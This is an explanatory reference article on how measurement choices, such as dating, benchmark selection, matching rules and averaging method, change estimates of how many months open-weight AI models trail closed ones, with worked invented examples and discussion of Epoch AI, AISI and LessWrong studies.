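# How measurement choices change estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed reasoning models

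## What the lag is and why estimates of it differ

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, are public. A closed model's parameters are private, and people can use the model only through its developer or the developer's partners, if at all. The best closed models have generally scored higher on tests of ability than the best open-weight models, and open-weight models have tended to match those scores some months later. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

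Analysts disagree less about the models than that range suggests. They count from different dates, use different tests and calculate the lag differently, and each of these choices can change the estimate by months.

The length of the lag matters most where a capability is dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the lag in cyberattack capabilities. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Nobody can do these things once thousands of people have copied a model's weights. Defenders therefore have only the months of the lag to prepare, using the best closed systems, before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

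Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some come with conditions on their use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts the open-weight models in its database into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but the divide between open and closed models is not the same as the one between China and the United States. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3-Max, while OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss-120b.

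### Why a reasoning model has no single score

A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, began what *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls the reasoning era. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Reasoning models work through problems in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Developers provide an effort setting (low, medium, high) or a token budget to control how many tokens a model uses, and the model's score depends on that choice.

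Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In its October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scores 137.97 with thinking off and 142.39 with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking. That 4.42-point difference is more than half the average 7-point lead that the best closed models had held over the best open-weight ones. The gains from more thinking shrink quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.16 without thinking, 138.21 with 16,000 tokens and 139.00 with 32,000, and gained only 0.14 more with 64,000. GPT-5 even scored slightly lower at high effort (148.45) than at medium (150.00), which is probably noise in the index.

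Estimates of the lag also depend on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and when the tester stops the run. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, up to step 11. It then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore found a lag of almost seven months, but a tester who stopped the runs early might well have reported four. The token budget made less difference on AISI's shorter tasks. The open models matched the same closed models with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks as they did with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

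### Frontier lines and the distances between them

Suppose every model has one agreed score. Let C(t) be the best score any closed model has reached by date t, and O(t) the best score any open-weight model has reached by then. Plotted against time, each is a frontier line. Both lines are step functions that stay flat until someone releases a better model, then jump up.

The vertical gap on date t is the difference in score:

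V(t) = C(t) − O(t)

The horizontal gap is a distance in time. To get it, take today's best open score, O(t), and find the first date on which the closed line reached that score. Call that date T(t). The backward-looking lag is then

B(t) = t − T(t)

The vertical gap is easier to compute, but its unit depends on the index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, the leading publicly available closed model, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 47, a gap of 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the same two models on another index from the same firm and got 368 and 337, a gap of 31. Neither gap is more correct, since the two indexes use different units. Months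 mean the same thing on every index, which is a good reason to measure the gap horizontally, and Raschka's horizontal figure for the pair was 93 days.

### A small example

The scores and dates below are invented. Four closed models and three open-weight models appear over 14 months, and the last row shows how things stand a month later.

| Month | Release | C(t) | O(t) | Vertical gap (points) | Backward-looking lag (months) |
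|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed 1, score 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 3 | Closed 2, score 60 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Open 1, score 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | Closed 3, score 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | Open 2, score 62 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | Closed 4, score 80 | 80 | 62 | 18 | 4 |
| 14 | Open 3, score 70 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | none | 80 | 70 | 10 | 7 |

At a fixed score of 60, the lag is seven months. Closed 2 reached that score in month 3, and Open 2 was the first open model to reach it, in month 10.

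If the lag is instead measured from the score Open 2 actually got, 62, the first closed model to have reached that score is Closed 3, in month 8. The lag on Open 2's release day is then two months, five months shorter than the previous estimate for the same model and day, because Closed 2 reached 60 but not 62. Real indices have errors of a few points, so estimates based on them can shift in the same way.

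Averaging the lag over all days gives a different estimate, six months. The best open model does not change between months 5 and 10, so the lag grows from five months to ten. It falls to two months when Open 2 arrives, then grows to six by month 14. Open 3 leaves it at six, because closed models had passed 70 in month 8, and it reaches seven by month 15. The lag therefore averages 7.5 months over the first five months, 4 over the next four, and 6.5 over the last one. Weighting these averages by the length of each period gives (5 × 7.5 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 6.5) / 10 = 6 months.

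The lag falls when a record-setting open model is released, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Its average over that period is the release-day lag plus half the wait for the next record-setting open model. Release-day estimates are therefore lower than daily averages on the same data, and the difference grows when open releases are rare. For example, by Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although none of the models involved had a new score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses only release days, and its gap of 2.2 months for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro is near the bottom of the range for 2026.

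The phrase "when closed models stood there" can be read in two ways. B(t) counts from the first day a closed model was as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate counts from the most recent day the best closed model was not significantly better than today's best open one. In the invented data, Open 3 ties with Closed 3, which led from month 8 until month 12. At its release, Open 3 is six months behind if we count from month 8 and two months behind if we count from month 12.

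### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models were at the level of the best open model today, so it can be calculated entirely from past data. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that in October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 scores at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

A new closed model does not change the backward-looking lag on the day it appears. In the example, Closed 4 raises the vertical gap from 8 points to 18 but leaves the lag at four months, because closed models still passed 62 in month 8. Tom's Hardware took the six-to-seven-month figure as the distance between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and supposed that the launch of the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 had widened it. The launch would have widened the vertical gap, but the backward-looking lag grows only as time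 passes without a better open model.

People who worry about the newest closed models usually want to know something different: how long until an open-weight model can do this? That is the forward-looking lag. Let U(t) be the first date on which the open line reaches C(t), the best closed score of today. Then

F(t) = U(t) − t

In the example, F is seven months on the day Closed 2 appears and six months on the day Closed 3 appears. Its value for Closed 4 is still unknown at month 15, because no open model has reached 80 in the three months since Closed 4 appeared. It is at least three months, but it could be four or fourteen. An analyst who averages only the completed waits leaves out the case people ask about, and the average will be too low if the unfinished waits turn out to be longer.

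A backward-looking lag can substitute for a forward-looking one only if open developers keep following at the same distance, which AISI does not assume. Its estimate of four to seven months covers how far open models trailed closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. AISI says its result on the shorter tasks does not indicate whether open models will repeat the much larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Extending a trend line is no more reliable. The AI company Doubleword did so half in jest in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, whose title gives the projected date for the gap to close. On that date, Raschka's measure stood at 93 days.

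### Six choices behind every estimate

Anyone who publishes a lag has settled six things, openly or not.

1. A model can have more than one birthday, and the analyst has to pick one: Epoch AI's records give OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months apart.
2. Somebody has to decide which closed model counts as the frontier, a choice that Cloutier and colleagues call subjective, and in their tests an open model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months but GPT-5.2 only after 6.
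3. The benchmark or index decides which abilities count, and the 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* run from four months on a general index to about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
4. A matching rule says when an open model has caught up, and Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 becomes six if the open model must score strictly higher instead of merely coming within the statistical noise.
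5. The method turns two frontier lines into one number, which in the invented data was two, six or seven months.
6. Cost can be held equal or ignored, and most comparisons ignore it, although a 100-million-token run in AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

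## Lags measured by score thresholds on single benchmarks

The threshold method measures the number of months between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model doing the same. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, applied this method to 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 lag measurements. Open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers mostly keep to themselves.

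### How the clock runs

The study sets thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points from 5% upwards. Each threshold gives one data point, the number of months between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

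The thresholds vary with the test. The testing organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, so its thresholds are in minutes. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, several models had similar scores, so the thresholds are closer together to distinguish them.

Two rules then remove data points. First, if the same pair of models accounts for several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once. Second, because few benchmarks have results for every important model, a data point is dropped if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the gap significantly. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made these judgements, and the authors published its reasons with the data. They reviewed its judgements and overruled some, each time to accept a point that Claude had rejected. Claude also wrote nearly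 all the code, and the authors spot-checked the final data against the raw scores.

Here is the procedure on the invented models used earlier, with a threshold every five points.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open model | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Closed 1, month 0 | Open 1, month 5 | 5 |
| 55 | Closed 2, month 3 | Open 2, month 10 | 7 |
| 60 | Closed 2, month 3 | Open 2, month 10 | duplicate |
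| 65 | Closed 3, month 8 | Open 3, month 14 | 6 |
| 70 | Closed 3, month 8 | Open 3, month 14 | duplicate |
| 75 | Closed 4, month 12 | none yet | still running |
| 80 | Closed 4, month 12 | none yet | still running |

Three pairs remain, and their average gap is six months. With a threshold at every point instead of every five points, Open 2's score of 62 also pairs it with Closed 3, which came two months earlier. This fourth pair lowers the average to five months, although no score or date has changed. Thresholds 20 points apart would miss Open 3.

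The rule about duplicates adds to this effect because it counts each gap once, even though the two-month gap covers two points of the scale and the seven-month gap covers ten. If every one-point threshold from 50 to 70 counted, the average would return to about six months. Closer thresholds can also give a benchmark more data points, and so more weight in the overall result.

### Private and public benchmarks

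On both private and public benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and it has grown since. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so the paper takes the shared pattern as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. Counting only Chinese open models makes little difference to the gap after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind. The paper also groups the benchmarks by the ability they test. Reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so this result may only reflect the difference between private and public benchmarks.

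The paper suggests that open developers may leave some benchmark questions in their training data or train towards the tests, which would raise their scores more on public benchmarks than on private ones. It also speculates that closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, which would make the lag longer on real work than on either kind of benchmark.

Cloutier and colleagues similarly write that developers can raise their scores on public tests by building training environments that closely mimic the tasks. They say that Kimi K3, an open model, may beat the closed Claude Fable 5 on their own set of four tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to better products built around the model. This is one firm's experience, and it doesn't measure the lag on real work in months.

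They find the opposite trend, however, with open models taking half as long in each era as in the one before to catch up with the closed model that began it. The lag was 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the threshold method with a single threshold per era, on a score averaged from four tests. R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1 on that average, so the lag continued until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. Their method therefore misses the low point that the 17-benchmark study finds in January 2025. Three eras are also very few observations from which to infer that the lag keeps halving.

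### The ten-month point for Kimi K2.5

A commenter on the LessWrong study asked how one of its data points could put Kimi K2.5, an open model, ten months behind. The commenter wrote that Grok 4 was the first closed model to beat it on ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI dates Grok 4 to 9 July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 to 27 January 2026, less than seven months later.

The authors replied that they assign every gap an open model closes to that model's release date. Kimi K2.5 crossed all the thresholds between the previous best open score and its own, and closed models had crossed the lowest of these well before Grok 4 appeared. A gap of about ten months had therefore existed until Kimi K2.5's release, although the authors agreed that the model itself was less than ten months behind. They count such gaps so that they can compare recent results fairly with older ones.

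In a second example from the same thread, the commenter asked what would happen if ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 40% or 52%. One of the authors agreed that V4 Pro would then pair with several closed models at once. By Epoch AI's dates, it would be about five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and nine and a half months behind Grok 4. All of these gaps would enter the study under 24 April 2026, the day V4 Pro came out.

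The study's figures therefore describe how long gaps last before an open model closes them. The study also treats them as the age of the closed models that today's best open models match, which is a different quantity. In the invented data, the gaps average six months, the same as the lag averaged over all days, while the release-day lags average 4.3 months. Gaps and daily lags stay close whenever closed scores rise at a steady pace and the thresholds are evenly spaced. A figure of eight to ten months and a release-day figure such as yaroslavvb's 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro measure different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict.

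### Which way the errors push

Each gap here is dated to the open model's release, which reduces the distortion from closed models' scores that no open model has yet matched. If gaps were dated to the closed model's release, these unfinished waits would be missing from recent months, and the lag would seem to shrink towards the present even if nothing had changed. However, the method records nothing between open releases, while the lag keeps growing.

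The effect of luck is harder to remove. A model's measured score is partly chance, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have had a good run. The paper calls this a winner's curse. It affects both sides, but most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances. Suppose that five closed models and one open model all have a true score of 59%, with random errors of about one point. The open model has a 16% chance of scoring 60% or more, while the chance that at least one of the five closed models reaches 60% is 58%. The recorded date of the first closed crossing therefore tends to be too early, which makes the estimated lag too long. The paper suggests that a more careful analysis could estimate the size of this effect, but does not include one.

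Missing results can make the measured lag too long, if a benchmark skipped the first open model to cross a threshold, or too short, if it skipped the first closed one. Open models are more likely to be missing. Epoch AI gave the same warning about its October 2025 estimate, because it had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, two recent open models that had probably moved the open frontier forward. In the thread on the LessWrong study, the commenter knew of no METR result for a Chinese model after Kimi K2's in November 2025. One of the study's authors had expected DeepSeek V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it had so far, and thought new results could still do so.

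Filling in missing scores with other people's results introduces a different error. According to the commenter, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 46% on its own version of ARC-AGI-2. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with about 69% in the official results. That six-point difference between testers is larger than the usual spacing of the study's thresholds, so it could by itself change when a measured lag begins or ends. The authors prefer not to mix the two sets.

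Hosting affects the private benchmarks most. To protect their questions, testers may run Chinese open models through outside companies that promise not to keep data. METR, Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) and the authors all do this. These hosts sometimes serve a model with bugs that slightly lower its scores, and a tester may not notice. Any such loss makes the open model reach the score threshold later, which lengthens the measured lag.

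The scores also come from different testers. Claude drafted an appendix to the study that traces who ran each test. Only three of the nine public benchmarks pass its check for a single independent tester and comparable settings throughout: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME (both competition mathematics), all run by Epoch AI. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, about 70% of the scores come from developers' own technical reports. The data for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, include five Chinese models that had to be added by hand. Every first crossing by an open model on that test relies on one of these added scores, which the appendix describes as self-reported. Developers choose favourable settings when they test their own models, so these scores probably make the estimated lag on public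 benchmarks too short.

Closed developers have an advantage on some private benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. It also ran its own tests of o3 and o3-mini. The two ARC-AGI benchmarks are only semi-private because testers have to send the questions to the servers running the model, which belong to the developer if the model is closed and to an outside host if it is open. If closed developers have gained from this exposure, their models crossed the thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long. The problem affects four of the eight private benchmarks, since FrontierMath's hardest tier counts as a separate benchmark.

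Most of these errors therefore lengthen the lag measured on private benchmarks, while self-reported scores for open models shorten the lag measured on public ones. Some of the difference between the two lags probably comes from how people obtained the scores, so training towards the tests need not explain all of it. A cleaner comparison would use only the benchmarks that pass the check, three public and three private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's). It would rest on far fewer data points, and poor hosting could still affect the private scores.

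### What a single benchmark gives

In the autumn of 2024, before the first strong open reasoning model, the measured lag depended even more on the benchmark. That November, TIME reported on a study in which Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. The study found a lag of six months on GPQA Diamond and 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the choice of test could change the estimate by more than a year.

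DeepSeek-R1 then narrowed the gap between open and closed models far more on some tests than on others. On MATH Level 5, Microsoft's open model Phi-4 had trailed o1 by 29 percentage points, while R1 trailed o3-mini, then the best model on that test, by two. On WeirdML, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but it did not match OpenAI's reasoning models.

WeirdML asks models to write code for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Each run allows five attempts and counts the best result, and the benchmark's makers usually average five runs per task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which they published in 2025, tracks the best open and closed models over time on this one test. On it, Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. TIME gives about 16 months for the same two models. The difference comes largely from the starting date. WeirdML needs a version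 of GPT-4 that can handle longer texts, and the first one still available dates from June 2023, three months after the original.

The next lag on WeirdML was longer than R1's results on other benchmarks would suggest. DeepSeek's May 2025 update improved on R1 but still scored below o1. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched the advance it began. The analysis found that the gap was not shrinking, but the conclusion was tentative because there was so little data.

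Open models took 4.3 months to match the first reasoning models on the thresholds that R1 crossed, 8.5 months on the four-test average of Cloutier and colleagues, and more than 11 months on WeirdML.

The seven-month estimate mentioned earlier comes from an IKEA furniture-assembly test, in which a model must interpret photographs and work out how parts fit together. When Epoch AI published the results in September 2026, the best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At closed models' average pace, seven months corresponds to about 36 points.

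The fast pace also makes the date less sensitive to errors in the score. This helps because the test has only 60 photos, taken from three furniture builds. If each photo counts as one question, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about six points, or a little over a month at that pace. On a test where scores rise by one point a month, the same error would move the lag by half a year. The real error is probably larger, because a model that misunderstands one build may get many of its questions wrong.

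### Why a nearly saturated test makes the lag look short

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, so it no longer separates them. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) describes this happening to GSM8K. Models had effectively solved the test within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022, and by late 2024 an open DeepSeek model matched Claude Sonnet at about 96%. Granite, a small open model with 8 billion parameters released in May 2026, scores 93%, while a Llama model of similar size scored 15% in July 2023. Granite is now three points below a leading closed model of 2024, but one can infer little from that gap about how the two would compare on harder work.

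Near the top of the scale, a fixed lead in ability produces a smaller and smaller lead in points. Suppose the share of right answers, p, follows the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

where a stands for ability and rises by 0.2 a month for both groups, a little slower than the best scores on the furniture test. Let open models be exactly six months behind, so that their a is always 1.2 lower. When the best closed model scores 50%, the best open one scores 23%. When the closed model reaches 97%, the open one has 91%. The vertical gap has fallen from 27 points to 6, and the lag is still six months.

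In practice, the measured lag also shrinks because scores have errors and many analysts treat a small difference as a tie. Suppose an open model is six months behind and counts as caught up once it comes within two points of the closed score. At a closed score of 50%, it needs 48%, which it reaches about 0.4 months before it would reach 50%, so the measured lag is 5.6 months. At a closed score of 97%, it needs 95%, which it reaches 2.7 months early, so the measured lag is 3.3 months. The reduction is larger at 97% because the curve is so flat near the top that gaining two points takes almost three months.

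The LessWrong study requires an open model to cross the threshold itself, which avoids the tie rule, but a score that is two points too high by chance has the same effect. The study's thresholds are also five points apart, so once a closed model has passed 95%, the only one left is a perfect score, which may be unreachable if the test's answer key contains errors. Closed models can then keep improving without starting a new lag measurement, and the last recorded lags are for thresholds that open models have already reached.

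Very low thresholds have a similar problem. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so guessing earns about 25%. Thresholds up to that level don't measure ability, and a lag calculated from them reflects only when someone first ran the test on each type of model.

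## Lags measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A composite index can track the best models for longer than a single benchmark can, because it puts results from easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI has twice used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the average lag, finding 3.5 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026.

### How many test scores become one

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

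score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the saturation example above. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from almost no right answers to almost all of them.

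Examiners use nearly the same formula, called item response theory, to grade people. They apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight.

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so the paper estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

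The scores alone do not determine the scale. The formula would predict the same results if every slope doubled and every ability and difficulty halved, or if the same constant were added to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%.

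The published ECI uses larger numbers than the paper does. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.00 and GPT-5 at medium effort scores 150.00, which suggests that Epoch AI used these two models to set the scale. Based on the models that appear in both lists, one unit in the paper equals about 22 ECI points. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.689 units a year after April 2024, or about 15 points. Epoch AI's figures for the ECI are 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, one point represents a little under a month of progress at the closed frontier.

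### Models with few scores

Some tests give a much more precise estimate of a model's ability than others. On the invented test, an error of two percentage points in GPT-5's score would move its estimated ability by about 0.02 units, or half an ECI point. On WinoGrande, where GPT-5 is close to the top of the curve, the same error would move it by about 0.3 units, or 7 ECI points, which is roughly six months of progress. The estimate for a model can therefore be far off if it has results on only a few tests and some of them are too easy or too hard for it.

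Ho and colleagues drop every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this requirement, the overall results stayed much the same, but more models scored far higher or lower than expected. The drawback of the requirement is that a new open model cannot affect the open frontier line until it has results on at least four benchmarks.

In October 2025, Epoch AI expected gpt-oss-120b, which had no score yet, to beat DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, however, gpt-oss-120b has 140.79 points and R1 has 142.19. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which also had no score in October, has 145.81, so it was Qwen3 rather than gpt-oss-120b that had moved the open frontier past R1 by October 2025.

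The May 2026 estimate has a similar gap in its data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has no ECI score in the table, so the estimate leaves it out for the last five weeks of a period of just under five months. If it was better than the best open model with a score, the true lag in those weeks was shorter than the measured one.

### One number for many skills

The formula represents each model's ability as a single number, although models are better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, than its overall ability predicts. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The formula still fits fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

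A lag measured on the index is therefore an average over skills, weighted by the mix of benchmarks. According to the paper, its mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If open models are closest to the frontier in those subjects, the ECI will show a shorter lag than an index with more office-work or image tests.

A common complaint about open models is that their developers train towards well-known benchmarks, and the same paper includes a relevant test. It estimated models' abilities separately on benchmarks for which large AI companies had published results and on benchmarks that none of them had mentioned. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this could be chance. The test also pooled open and closed models. Inflation of 0.12 units would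 hide about two months of the lag if it occurred only in open models, but would not change the lag if it occurred equally in both.

### October 2025: an average over scores

For its first estimate, Epoch AI drew the two frontier lines from January 2023 to October 2025 and measured the horizontal distance between them at every score both lines had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline figure is three months. The average vertical gap across dates was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

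An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as catching up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Requiring the open model to at least match GPT-4's score would have added less than three months to the lag, because Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128.

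The average lag of 3.5 months covers one lag of 14 months and another of about one month. The shorter one ended with Llama 3.1 405B, which counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, 33 days after that model's release. No gap remained until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Like any average of completed waits, the horizontal average, which is taken over scores, leaves out scores that no open model has reached. By October 2025 the best open model with a score had about 140 points and GPT-5 had 150. The horizontal average therefore excluded the scores in between, although closed models had reached some of them months earlier. The vertical average did not have this problem, because the vertical distance between the two lines can be measured on every date.

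### May 2026: an average over days

For the second estimate, Epoch AI identified the open model with the highest ECI score to date on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since. This lag averaged four months. The vertical gap in ECI scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

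| | October 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average taken over | scores | days |
| Lag counted from | the day the matched closed model appeared | the last day a matched closed model led |
| Average lag | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3) | 4 months |
| Average vertical gap | 7 points (0–14) | 8 points (7–11) |

The choice of starting point affects the estimated lag more than whether the average is taken over scores or days. On the invented models from the first part of this reference, averaging over scores gives 6.1 months, and averaging over days gives 6.0 if the count starts when a closed model first reached the open model's score. The May procedure gives 4.1 months on the same data because two of the three open models tie exactly with a closed one, and the procedure excludes from the lag the whole time that the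 tied closed model stayed in the lead.

GPT-4 shows how large this credit can be. Claude 3 Opus (with a score of 126.79) had overtaken it by the end of February 2024. If no other model with a score had done so earlier, GPT-4 led the index for almost a year. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 appeared, but only two to three months after GPT-4 lost the lead. Both lags are correct. The longer one is the age of the technology open developers had reproduced, and the shorter one is how long closed developers had been offering something better.

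Counting by days also lengthens the estimate, because the lag keeps growing while open developers work towards a score they have not reached. The October average left out these unfinished lags. Because the two changes move the estimate in opposite directions, the rise from 3.5 to 4 months is not evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is also well inside the October interval.

The 7-point and 8-point figures are also hard to compare because the index changed. In October, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which were about 6 points apart in its table. In its May 2026 table, they are 2.7 points apart. GPT-5's lead over the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 shrank from 10.4 points to 7.8 between the two tables.

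The benchmark results behind the index and the treatment of reasoning effort had changed between the two editions, but the models had not. The October table has separate scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking, while the May table has one score, 147.15, for all its settings. A shift of 2.6 points in the gap between two old models equals about two months of progress, so tracking the lag over time requires recalculating the old values on the new edition.

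### How close an open model has to come

Both estimates allow for noise. In the May procedure, Epoch AI does this with a bootstrap, a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular data used. It draws scores at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, until it has a new list of the same length, and then refits the whole index on that list. It repeats this many times. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refitted indexes.

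The comparison is paired, so the two models' scores always come from the same refitted index. This matters because much of the error seems to be common to all recent models. Kimi K2.6, the best open model with a score in the May table, has 151.60 points and an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, has 153.45 and an interval from 150.79 to 161.36. The intervals mostly overlap, and both extend much further up than down. If a refitted index raises one model by 7 points, it probably raises the other by nearly as much, so the difference between them is much less uncertain than either score.

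Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above it, came out 5.0 months earlier, on 18 November 2025. GPT-5, which scores just below Kimi K2.6 at 150.00, came out 8.4 months earlier, on 7 August 2025. The table below shows how the lag on Kimi K2.6's release day depends on which closed leader it counts as having matched.

| Latest closed leader matched | ECI score | Lost the lead on | Lag (months) |
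|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 147.43 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 19 February 2026 | 2.0 |

Under a strict rule, Kimi K2.6 has matched GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is 5.0 months. Under the 5% rule, it may also match one or more of the models further down. GPT-5.2 Pro scores only 0.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, but it led for eight weeks. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5.1% of the refitted indexes, the lag would be at most 2.4 months, but if it did so in 4.9%, the lag could be 4.3 months.

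Epoch AI's average lag rises from four months to six when an open model must have the strictly higher score. At 14 to 15 points a year, two months correspond to about 2.4 points. The 5% rule therefore has roughly the same effect as adding 2.4 points to the open model's score, although the exact effect on any day depends on how long each closed model led.

### Which rule suits which question

The best single estimate of the lag comes from comparing the scores directly, with no allowance for noise, because an error is then about as likely to put the open model too high as too low, apart from the winner's curse described earlier. On the May data, this gives a lag of six months.

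The 5% rule is better for someone who can't risk preparing too late, such as a defender who wants to know how soon an open model might match the closed models of a given month, because it gives roughly the shortest lag that the benchmark results do not rule out. Reporting it as the average lag, without the strict figure beside it, may lead readers to mistake a lower limit for a central estimate.

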